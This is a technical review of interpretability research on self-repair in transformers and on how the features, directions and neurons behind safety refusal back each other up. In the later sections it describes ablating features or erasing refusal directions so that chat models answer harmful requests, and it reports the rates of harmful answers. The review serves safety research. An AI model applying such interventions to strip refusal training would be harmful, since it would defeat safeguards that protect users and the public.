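Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in late MLP layers often account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, they removed one late attention head and measured how each neuron in the final layer responded. In more than 40% of cases, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

Many of the components that contributed most to self-repair were erasure neurons, which lower the logit that an earlier component raises. Suppose a head P adds 1 to a logit and a neuron N responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. When P is ablated, N stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The self-repair is the difference, 0.7.

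An eraser and a backup can produce the same interaction. In the table, the backup adds 0.7 when the main part is missing and nothing otherwise. A negative effect means the removal raises the score.

| Pair | Remove the main part | Remove the other part | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main part and eraser | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| Main part and backup | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | +0.7 |

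A positive interaction therefore doesn't prove that two components can stand in for each other. The effect of removing the second component alone and the size of the joint effect both distinguish backup pairs from pairs that interact positively without backing each other up. Only a backup pair has a function that removing the first component alone doesn't reveal.

Different neurons do the repair on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that contributed most to the repair on each of the tokens with the most repair. No neuron ranked in the top ten on more than 16% of those tokens. They also estimate that about 40% of the final layer's neurons shift slightly after such an ablation, in directions that largely cancel. Experimenters therefore have no short, fixed list of neurons to remove if they want to switch off the repair along with the head.

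Attention heads can oppose earlier components too. On the name task, Wang and colleagues found two heads that lowered the logit of the right name, and they suspected that these heads helped the model hedge its predictions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, identified what one of them does in ordinary text. Earlier components often predict that a word already in the text will appear again, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and". When this happens, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit, which makes other words, such as "war", more likely. When the researchers deleted everything the head did except for this procedure, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

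Copy suppression leads to self-repair because a copy-suppressing head suppresses only what the model is already predicting. Once the name movers are removed, the correct name is no longer a strong prediction, so the suppressing heads no longer suppress it. McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and added up the changes in the direct effects of later heads. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total repair.

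The backup heads responded to the same removal through a different mechanism. They attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, so removing the name movers increases their attention to it. The suppressing heads, by contrast, attend more to a name that the name movers are copying, and they lower its logit. When McDougall and colleagues left the prediction of the name out of the change they passed on to the backup heads, most of these heads responded about as strongly as before. The backup heads therefore respond not only to that prediction but also to something else in the residual stream that indicates another head has already copied the name. The researchers could not identify this signal.

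A suppressing head can have a backup. Once the first head has lowered a word's logit, the second has less to suppress, so removing the first often makes the second suppress more. Components that oppose a behaviour can therefore be as redundant as those that support it.

### Is the compensation already there before the ablation?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most components that compensate for an ablation were already opposing a signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, and that the ablation only reduces this opposition. Self-repair is usually described instead as a component reacting to damage. A single ablation cannot distinguish these explanations because it compares only two states of the ablated component, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually.

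They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true, pairing each true statement with a false one in the same wording. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. Let a be such a neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the paired statement, and m the average of the two. If an experimenter sets the neuron to a value v, the dose is

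λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its values for true and false statements, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement.

Common ablation methods give arbitrary doses on this scale. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m = 2. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × 2 / (1 − 3) = −2, which reverses the signal and pushes the neuron beyond its usual value for a false statement. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives 2 × 2 / (3 − 1) = +2, which doubles the signal for "false". Mean ablation does better on average, but it can still give a large dose when a pair's two activations are close together.

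Ahmad and colleagues measured how much 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, contributed to the right verdict at each dose. They selected the directions from the weights alone, because these raised or lowered the logits of words about truth and falsehood. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contributions followed a nearly straight line,

E(λ) = b + γλ,

where b is a baseline and γ is the strength of the coupling. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81. In 52 of these it was negative, so the direction gave more support to the verdict as the main signal weakened. The researchers call these counterweights. They fitted the lines at three doses and then tested them at two others, where the typical error was 9% of a direction's range. A component that switched on only after serious damage would have stayed flat and then risen.

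Two made-up directions show how much the choice of dose affects the apparent repair.

| Dose λ | Counterweight with b = 0.5, γ = −1.5 | Counterweight with b = 1, γ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 |

An ablation that leaves the signal at 0.5 would show 0.75 of repair from the first direction, and one that leaves it at −1 would show 3. The second direction contributes nothing in the intact model and supports the verdict as the signal weakens. It fits the definition of a backup component, yet it follows the same rule at every signal strength. A straight line can thus describe a backup as well as a component that visibly opposes the verdict in the intact model. Backups are still real, but they need no mechanism for detecting damage.

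On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the test could assess followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the name movers suppressed the backup heads in the intact model.

In the same experiments, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is compatible with the 30% from Rushing and Nanda because the two studies used different interventions and divided by different quantities. Removing a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, but swapping a neuron's activation for its value on a paired statement does not necessarily do so.

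In the three models where two neurons carried the signal, changing both moved the later directions more than changing either one alone. At small doses, the joint response exceeded the sum of the two separate responses. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the fact that when only one neuron is changed, the other still supplies part of the signal. An experimenter who removes one component at a time would therefore underestimate how strongly the rest of the model can compensate.

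This evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, and from directions chosen because their vocabulary was easy to read. The response also stops being linear at doses beyond −1, where it levels off. These results don't show that refusal works the same way, and researchers have looked separately for refusal features that stay inactive until others are removed.

Components nevertheless often oppose each other when models process ordinary text. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite). Layers further apart showed no such opposition. When the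 researchers scaled one layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition grew or shrank almost in proportion.

Layers correct for some changes in their input but amplify others. Patrawala and colleagues approximated each layer's response as linear and found the directions along which the layer responds to a change in its input by adding k times that change. A change of size 1 therefore has a net size of 1 + k after the layer. They looked at the fifty directions along which the previous layer's output was strongest, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. Where the next layer opposed the previous one, the values of k for these directions clustered around −1 and 0.5. At −1 the next layer cancels the change completely, and at 0.5 it amplifies the change to 1.5. Removing a layer's output along a cancelled direction would therefore have little effect one layer later, while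 removing it along an amplified direction would do more damage than the output's size suggests. These figures describe vectors in the residual stream, not the logits of particular answers, so we can't infer from them how much of an answer the model would restore.

### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Models also recover from damage to their input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained a small transformer, with ten layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, to continue arithmetic sequences. The model was trained only on clean sequences, but when they replaced 10% of the numbers with zeros, it still predicted the next number correctly 94.9% of the time.

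To test whether this recovery depended on particular heads, they flattened the attention patterns of four, six or all eight heads in one layer, so that each flattened head copied a plain average of the preceding tokens. The table gives the results of flattening all eight, averaged across layers.

| Numbers corrupted | Accuracy with all heads working | Accuracy with one layer's heads flattened |
|---|---|---|
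| 10% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 22.5% |

With fewer heads flattened, the largest fall was from 22.6% to 18.9%. Garg and Beck conclude that recovery does not depend on the heads of any single layer. The averages do not establish this, because one layer could be essential while the other nine had little effect. They did not remove heads from several layers together, so the experiment does not show whether heads in different layers compensate for each other. They also studied five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters but did not ablate heads in any of them.

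Garg and Beck point out that recovering from a corrupted number sequence differs from self-repair. When the sequence is corrupted, the model still has all its components and can infer the rule from the many numbers left intact. In self-repair, the model has intact input but must compensate for an ablated component, so success at one doesn't imply success at the other.

### Why would a model repair itself?

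Users don't ablate attention heads, so the ability to compensate for a missing one appears to bring a model no benefit. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small acquired this ability from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not rely too heavily on any one of them. But dropout is not necessary for self-repair, because Google DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model without dropout and the model still compensated for ablation.

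Dropout might still strengthen particular mechanisms. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. The comparison is inconclusive because GPT-2, unlike Pythia, also uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score them, which tends to make it repeat the current word and may give it more copying to suppress. By contrast, Patrawala and colleagues did not find the correction between neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and they suggest that dropout in those designs may explain its absence.

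*The Hydra Effect* conjectures that training may encourage backup components even without deliberate dropout. Training changes the weights in many small steps, some of which may accidentally break a component, and a model with backups would lose less performance when this happened. The conjecture remains untested.

Redundancy can also disappear during training, as one small experiment shows. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows two heads in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model that help it work out the meaning of ambiguous words. Early in training, removing both heads did far more damage than removing either one. By the end, removing one did nearly as much damage as removing both, so any tendency of accidental breakage to favour backups did not preserve this one.

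Rushing and Nanda favour a different explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer refines a draft of the answer in the residual stream. Several heads in different layers can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is absent and a later head does the job, so backup doesn't require a special mechanism for handling damage.

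Some of the evidence comes from backup heads, which sometimes copy names in ordinary text even when nothing is missing. They also start copying names on the name task when an experimenter gives them the version of the residual stream that the name movers read. Rushing and Nanda found other heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input, which suggests that these heads do less when their result is already present.

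Other observations count against the iterative inference hypothesis as a general account. Rushing and Nanda report informally that models do not seem to repair the loss of some basic heads, such as those that copy information from the previous token. The name task also relies on chains of specialised heads, which later layers cannot easily rebuild. The hypothesis may fit the last steps of a computation, where many heads can add to the same answer, better than it fits the early steps that supply those heads with input.

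Models may learn erasure and copy suppression for reasons unrelated to repair. Training penalizes a model heavily when it is confident and wrong, so heads and neurons that weaken its strongest predictions can be useful on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues found that the suppressing head they studied reduces overconfidence, but they could not tell whether it formed for that reason. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this directly.

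This opposition appears to develop before a model learns to behave as an assistant. In published intermediate versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the correction between layers was absent 5% of the way through pretraining and had begun to appear by 21%. Ahmad and colleagues found the same compensating response in their four models before instruction training, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. They could also partly predict a counterweight's strength from the weights alone, by checking how closely the direction it reads matches the direction the main neuron writes. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the model. Developers who add refusal training to such a model therefore start with a network that already has ways to compensate for lost components.

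## Do the features and directions behind refusal back each other up?

Some of the features behind refusal do nothing in the intact model and switch on when an experimenter ablates others, as a backup component would. The direct evidence comes from one study of two small models. Researchers have also found many directions in the residual stream that control refusal. This is weaker evidence of backup, because erasing just one of them often stops a model from refusing.

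### Features that stay silent until others are removed

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, 2026) studied the chat models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used sparse autoencoders to describe the residual stream as features, and tested 861 harmful prompts. For each prompt, they looked for a small set of features that, when ablated together, turned a refusal into a harmful answer, as judged by another model. They started with features that point roughly along the refusal direction and discarded those that contributed little.

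They then checked whether the features they had found were active on these prompts. Most had an activation of exactly zero. Yet when the researchers left the inactive features out of the ablation, many of the harmful answers disappeared.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features found | 110 | 2,538 |
| Silent on the prompts concerned | 77 | 1,656 |
| Harmful answers with all of them ablated | about 603 (70%) | about 284 (33%) |
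| Harmful answers with the silent ones left out | 372 (43%) | 103 (12%) |

Ablating a feature sets its activation to zero, so ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing. This holds exactly here because the researchers added back the part of each stream vector that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Ablating a silent feature can therefore matter only if ablating other features activates it. This can happen because the features sit in different layers, and ablating a feature in an early layer changes the input to later layers.

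Ablating the silent features alone had no effect, so the interaction is the roughly 231 harmful answers in Llama and 181 in Gemma that appeared only when these features were ablated along with the others. A yes-or-no score can make independent components look like backups, but it can't explain this result, because ablating a feature that stayed at zero throughout would make no difference on any scale.

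A feature that is silent on the prompt might instead become active while the model writes its answer, even without an earlier ablation. Prakash and colleagues therefore ablated the active features and recorded whether the silent ones became active. In Llama, 74% of the silent features did so at tokens that the chat format adds to the prompt, which directly confirms the reactivation for most of them.

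As a control, the researchers ablated an equal number of randomly chosen active features on each prompt. Llama then gave no harmful answers and Gemma gave five, so ablating many features does not generally stop the models from refusing. Because the random features were all active, the control does not show whether adding random silent features to the ablation would also have changed the result.

### Factorization machines and pairs of features

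To look for further features, Prakash and colleagues used a factorization machine, a statistical model that makes predictions from single inputs and from pairs of inputs. If xᵢ is the activation of feature i, its prediction is

ŷ = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ) xᵢxⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all pairs. Each feature has a weight wᵢ and a short vector vᵢ, and the dot product of two vectors gives the weight of that pair. If two features have activations of 2 and 3 and their vectors have a dot product of 0.5, the pair adds 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 to the prediction. The vectors save a great deal of fitting. With 2,538 features there are about 3.2 million pairs, but vectors of 20 numbers each require only 50,760 numbers in total.

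The researchers trained the factorization machine to tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones, which it did with 98% accuracy. They then added active features whose vectors resembled those already in their sets. Ablating the extended sets in Llama produced harmful answers to about 491 prompts (57%). For comparison, they trained a linear probe, which has the same formula without the pair terms. Ablating the features that the probe weighted most heavily produced only 101 harmful answers, and the researchers concluded that refusal features interact non-linearly.

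The comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the factorization machine's list was built around features already known to matter, while the probe's list was ranked by weight alone. This may explain part of the difference. The pair terms also help predict whether a prompt is harmful using the intact model, which is different from measuring how two ablations interact. A pair term is zero whenever either feature is inactive, so the formula cannot represent an inactive feature taking over from an active one.

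The extended sets left out the silent features and did worse than the original sets, which is a stronger sign that the silent features matter. In Llama, the harmful-answer rate fell from 70% to 57% even though the number of distinct features grew from 110 to 556. In Gemma, the rate fell from 33% to 31%.

The two models differed in how the original and added features depended on each other.

| Features ablated | Response in Llama | Response in Gemma |
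|---|---|---|
| Added | 12% of the active original features switched off, and the rest lost 81% of their activation | 3% of the active original features switched off, and the rest did not weaken |
| Original | 10% of the added features switched off, with an average drop in activation of 32% | All the added features switched off |

In Llama, ablating the added features alone was enough in 330 of 372 cases. In Gemma, it was enough in only eight cases, about 3%. Gemma's added features seem to depend on the original ones but have little influence on them, while in Llama each group helps keep the other active. Refusal in these models therefore appears to involve chains, where removing one component switches off another, as well as backups.

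### Are the silent features really backups for refusal?

Most of the reactivation in Llama happened at the marker that opens every text, which accounted for about 97% of the features that switched on at chat-format tokens. Attention heads copy information only from earlier tokens, and no token comes before this marker. For a given set of ablated features, activity on the marker is therefore the same whatever the user asks, so the features reactivated there cannot be detecting harm. They could still affect refusal, because attention heads can copy information from the marker to every later token, but this looks more like a side effect of the ablation than a second harm detector. In Gemma, the reactivation was spread over many tokens, and the opening marker accounted for only 16%.

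The researchers also forced these features on at the opening marker while the models answered harmless requests, and the extended version of the paper, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), lists the results. At a low setting, Gemma called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and at a higher setting it refused to discuss the topic. Its answer to a request for prime numbers changed only at still higher settings. Llama never clearly refused, and its text broke down into repetitions with an occasional "no". The features can push Gemma towards refusal, but the evidence for Llama is weak.

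Ablating the features also damaged Llama's general ability to predict text. Its prediction loss on a broad sample of documents rose from 2.46 to 3.35, so it typically gave the correct next token about 41% of the probability it had before. Gemma's loss rose only from 3.40 to 3.55. Erasing the refusal direction left Llama's loss at 2.46. Llama may therefore have lost some refusals because of the broader damage from ablating the features, although its answers still had to be coherent enough for the judge to call them harmful.

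The meaning of the features is uncertain too. Prakash and colleagues labelled features with the kinds of harm that activated them, but the labels' agreement with the majority view of three people was only 13.42%. The ablation results do not depend on the labels, but we cannot use them to determine what the backup features do. Autoencoders trained from different random starts also learn partly different features.

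The sudden switch from inactive to active may be partly an artefact of the autoencoder, which sets a feature to zero until its signal passes a threshold. A gradual change in the stream can therefore look sudden. Ahmad and colleagues found that many compensating components respond in proportion to the signal they oppose. Prakash and colleagues compared only the intact and ablated states, so their results fit either a gradual response or a sudden one. They also caution that larger models have yet to be tested.

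### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations over prompts. They looked for two properties: adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and erasing it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its responses to harmless ones.

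They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. Take N directions b₁, …, b_N of length one, all at right angles to each other. The cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. Negative values are excluded because −b₁ would weaken refusal where b₁ strengthens it.

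Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and erased them one at a time. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect. That number rose more slowly in larger Qwen models, possibly because their longer residual stream vectors have room for more distinct directions.

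A cone shows that refusal can be disrupted in many ways, which is different from redundancy. If b₁ and b₂ could each produce refusal without the other, the model would still refuse after we erased only b₁. In a cone, erasing either one tends to end refusal, as we would expect if refusal needed both.

### Why directions at right angles can interact

Erasing a direction from the stream doesn't immediately change the components perpendicular to it, but the next layer takes the altered stream as input and may then add a different amount along a perpendicular direction. Suppose the stream contains 3 units of a direction v and 2 units of a perpendicular direction r, and the next layer adds half the amount of v to r. The intact model ends up with 3.5 units of r, but erasing v before that layer leaves only 2.

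Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of influence in Gemma-2-2B. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual one, which is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Erasing either direction still weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if erasing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the stream unchanged at every layer considered. Their search penalised any such change at the last token of the prompt. It found several directions that were nearly independent of the usual one and of each other. Each new direction tended to have a weaker effect, but still a much larger one than a random vector. When the researchers erased several together in Gemma-2-2B, the harmful-answer rate rose with each addition and then levelled off.

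They interpret this as evidence of separate mechanisms. If so, the mechanisms are not backups that switch on when another fails, because a direction that grew stronger when another was erased would break the independence condition. The mechanisms could still be redundant if each alone contributed enough to keep the refusal gap above zero.

Even independence and a larger joint effect do not prove that there are two mechanisms. Suppose the stream is (4, 0) and the model's decision depends only on the first coordinate. Erasing the direction (1, 1)/√2 changes the stream to (2, −2), which halves the first coordinate but leaves the amount along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 unchanged. Erasing both directions gives (0, 0). The directions pass an independence test based on these amounts, and their effects add up, yet the model has only one decision signal. A test based on cosine similarity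 would detect a change in this example because erasing a direction shortens the stream, but a real stream has thousands of other coordinates, so its length, and therefore the cosine, would hardly change.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar ambiguity when adding vectors to the residual stream. In two models and for five traits, vectors pointing in clearly different directions produced indistinguishable behaviour. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods of choosing which parts of a model to edit so that it refuses. Their choices overlapped by only 3–6%, but both edits installed refusal, which the paper attributes to a redundant subspace. However, this result does not show that an unedited model already contains two mechanisms for refusal.

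### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Two refusal-related directions can also have different functions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the residual stream at the last token of a user's request with the residual stream at the end of the fixed tokens that the chat format inserts before the answer. They included harmful requests that the model had mistakenly answered and harmless ones that it had mistakenly refused.

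At the end of the request, the mistaken cases grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered resembled the harmful requests it refused. After the fixed tokens, the cases grouped by response, and the same request resembled harmless ones that the model answered. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, but in Llama 2 the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1.

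To separate the two roles, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

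A reader of the LessWrong version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it. One author agreed in reply that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by promoting words that express refusal. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ than that either one contains the whole decision to refuse.

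If recognising harm feeds into refusal, the two directions act in sequence rather than as backups for each other. Zhao and colleagues found further support for this when they fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests. The model's harmfulness signal stayed largely unchanged but did not restore refusal. The researchers did not erase both directions together, so they could not measure the interaction between them.

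A later paper, *HARC* (2026), also found that harmfulness and refusal are separable directions. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness direction varies more between kinds of harm than the refusal direction does. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* likewise found that, in an Olmo model, the directions for different kinds of harm share a structured space but do not converge on one line.

### Many contributors to a shared direction

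Different kinds of refusal also have their own directions. Joad and colleagues computed one for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4–0.6. Adding any of the directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

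The effects of erasing directions varied much more. In the three models tested, erasing a direction computed from a single category usually removed less than a quarter of the refusals in a mixed test set. Erasing one direction computed from all eleven categories removed 70–87%. If each category had its own complete mechanism that could take over for the others, erasing a single shared direction should not have had such a broad effect.

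Some parts of refusal are still specific to one category of request. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions. The directions they found for the two categories in Gemma-2-9B were about 75 degrees apart. Ablating features tied to harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55%, but the model still refused every question about itself. Ablating features tied to questions about the model cut refusals of those questions to 35%, but the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

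Each test used only 10–20 prompts, and part of the second drop reflects wording. According to a judge model's ratings, ablation mostly turned formal refusals into evasive replies, and the model disclosed little more than before. Khindkar and Povarova also added the direction for harmful requests while the model was refusing questions about itself. The model usually still refused, but its use of words about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. A direction can therefore affect how a model refuses even when another part of the model has already determined whether it refuses.

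Other experiments suggest that much of the refusal signal passes through a shared direction. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) selected 3,000 of about 261,000 connections between a model's components. On 64 harmful prompts, the model refused 93.8% of the time when intact and 95.3% when only those connections kept their normal values. Ablating those connections instead reduced refusals to 20.3%. Restoring only the amount of the refusal direction at each prompt token recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal score. According to the paper, this result depends on the chosen circuit and does not mean that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

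In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably, increasing the number from one to five and looking for the point where adding more stopped helping. For refusals caused by safety training, one direction was enough in both models they tested, though several different directions worked about equally well. When they instead told the models to refuse every request, even five directions did not capture the behaviour.

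These findings are compatible with the backup features in Llama and Gemma. Prakash and colleagues began with features that point roughly along the refusal direction. If one is missing, another can write along the same direction and keep the model refusing. Erasing the direction at every layer removes that contribution whichever feature wrote it. Refusal can therefore be redundant across features but still break easily when an experimenter erases the direction.

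Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation for the shared direction. During training, a refusal that begins with a given token pushes the final stream towards the vector that scores that token. If most training refusals begin with "I'm sorry", most of these pushes point the same way. Labunets measures their spread with the stable rank, which is 1 if a set of vectors lies along one line and k if they are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. For the first tokens of the training refusals, it equals

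1 / (share of refusals that start with the most common token).

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal has the same first token and 4 if refusals are split equally among four first tokens. The formula describes only the training targets, because the model's existing predictions and the overlap between token vectors change the spread of the actual updates. In a case study of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, Labunets found that when refusals had more varied openings, activation changes were more widely spread and erasing a single direction removed fewer refusals.

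A model that spreads refusal over more directions may need all of them, so the extra directions are not necessarily backups. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* trains models explicitly for backup. In each round, the researchers erase every refusal direction found so far and train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, so any refusal it learns must work without those directions.

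## When do the effects of removing several safety neurons add up?

The effects of removing several safety neurons add up when removing one doesn't change how the rest of the model responds to removing the others. In Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, Liu and colleagues found that the effects of removing pairs of their strongest safety neurons were within about 2% of additive on the refusal gap. Llama models deviated more from additivity. The test was also unlikely to include pairs in which one neuron backs up the other, which would have deviated most.

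Liu and colleagues needed additivity because they score neurons one at a time. A neuron's score is

I = c × Δa,

where c is the direct effect of one unit of the neuron's activation on the refusal gap, and Δa is the change in activation between a harmful prompt and an altered version of it. A neuron with c = 0.5 whose activation falls by 4 scores −2. They ranked all 350,208 neurons by the size of this score on 16 harmful prompts and kept the top 50. Such a ranking finds the most important group only if a neuron's contribution doesn't depend on which others are present.

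The set hardly changed with the choice of prompts. Two searches, each on a random half of the prompts, shared 47 of their 50 neurons, an overlap (IoU) of 47/53 = 0.89. The set changed more with the method. Three ways of altering the prompts gave sets that shared 31–36 neurons, and scoring refusal by a different first token left only 30% of the neurons in common. Even a stable set doesn't rule out other neurons that could serve the same function, because the same scoring rule would exclude them in every search.

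### Three tests of additivity

Liu and colleagues removed the 15 top-ranked neurons one at a time and in all 105 pairs, then divided the size of each pair's interaction by its joint effect. This ratio averaged 0.022 among the pairs they kept, so if removing a pair lowered the gap by 2, that effect would typically differ from the sum of the two separate effects by about 0.04. They also report 0.003 for the pair with the strongest interaction, but this cannot be the largest violation of additivity because it is below the average.

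In a second test they split the 50 neurons into 22 that write towards refusing tokens and 28 that write towards complying ones. The second group can still support refusal, because neurons of this type can have negative activations, which reverse what they write. Removing both groups together lowered the gap by an amount within 12.6% of the sum of their separate effects. They report the size of this difference but not its sign, so the result is consistent with either backup or a chain.

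In the third test, the predicted effect of removing a whole set was the sum of the neurons' direct effects in the intact model. For the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, the prediction was off by 3.7%. The table shows the measured effect divided by the predicted effect, with both averaged over prompts for Qwen before dividing.

| Neurons removed | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
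| 200 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 1.37 |

In Llama, removing the neurons had an effect 11–37% larger than predicted, and the excess grew with the size of the set. This excess could arise without any interaction among the removed neurons, because the prediction sums direct effects while the measurement is a total effect. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the gap and also excites a later head that adds 1. Removing only this neuron lowers the gap by 3, which is 1.5 times the prediction, even though no other neuron was removed. To isolate interactions, we would need to compare the joint effect with the sum of the total effects of removing each neuron alone.

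The third test also measured the amount of the refusal signal in the final stream before normalisation, a scale on which effects add more easily. On this scale, removing 1,000 neurons from Qwen had 1.7 times the effect of removing 50. The fall in the refusal gap itself grew from 49% to 120%, a factor of 2.4.

### Why neurons in different layers can interact

All the neurons in an MLP block receive the same input. Removing one changes the block's output but not its input, so the other neurons' activations stay the same. Liu and colleagues conclude that the effects of removing two neurons in the same layer add up exactly.

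The effects of removing neurons in the same layer add up in the layer's output to the residual stream, but not always in the final answer, because later components respond to the combined output. Neurons in the same layer can therefore be redundant even though they do not affect each other, like the two heads of the OR gate described earlier.

Neurons in different layers can also affect each other directly. Suppose an early neuron adds 2 to the gap and a later one adds 1, but the later one adds 1.5 when the early one is missing. Removing the early neuron lowers the gap by 1.5, removing the later one lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 3, so the interaction is +0.5. If the later neuron instead depended on the early one and added only 0.5 without it, the single effects would be 2.5 and 1, and the interaction would be −0.5.

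The measurements fit this account in Llama-3.1-8B, where the average violation was 0.064 for pairs in the same layer and 0.259 for pairs in different layers. Seven of the 15 neurons shared a layer near the end of the network, which leaves few later components to respond to their combined output. In Qwen3-4B, the two averages were 0.020 and 0.026, too close to tell apart.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether interactions between pairs of neurons explain why the effect of removing a whole set differs from the sum of the single-removal effects. They measured 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B, added up the interactions on each prompt, and compared the totals with that difference. The correlations were 0.20 and 0.18, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the pair interactions are mostly noise. With 16 prompts, however, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.6.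 The Llama pairs also came from only the top 30 neurons, and 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs.

Attention heads may carry the influence between layers. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that a neuron reads the residual stream at a single token and cannot compare tokens. It therefore depends on heads for information about the rest of the prompt. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) found that heads also depend on one another. In each of three models, he removed one early head and measured the direct effects of selected later heads on refusal. These effects fell for five of six heads in a Qwen model, three of five in a Phi model and two of three in a Gemma model. The early head in Qwen had itself contributed less than 1% of the direct effect on the output.

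In the Phi model, removing that kind of head alone preserved all 30 test refusals. Removing a group of heads around it left 28, and removing 26 heads across several layers left 18. Frank did not measure all 26 heads separately, so we can't tell whether removing them together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

### Which pairs the test leaves out

For Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues kept a pair only if at least one of its neurons changed the gap by more than 0.5 on its own, because dividing by a small effect magnifies noise. In one medical model in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, for example, an interaction of 0.122 was 68% of the summed effects because the sum was only 0.18.

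But this filter removes the pairs that matter most for redundancy. The pair of backups in the earlier toy example has a violation of 0.9, about forty times the reported average, but the filter would discard it because ablating either backup alone has an effect below 0.5.

A pair with one active neuron and one silent backup could pass the filter if the active neuron still had a large enough effect alone, but the backup would rarely be tested. If its activation is zero on both versions of the prompt, its Δa and score are also zero, so it cannot rank among the top 15. A search of this kind would therefore miss features that stay silent until others are removed, which researchers have found in two other models.

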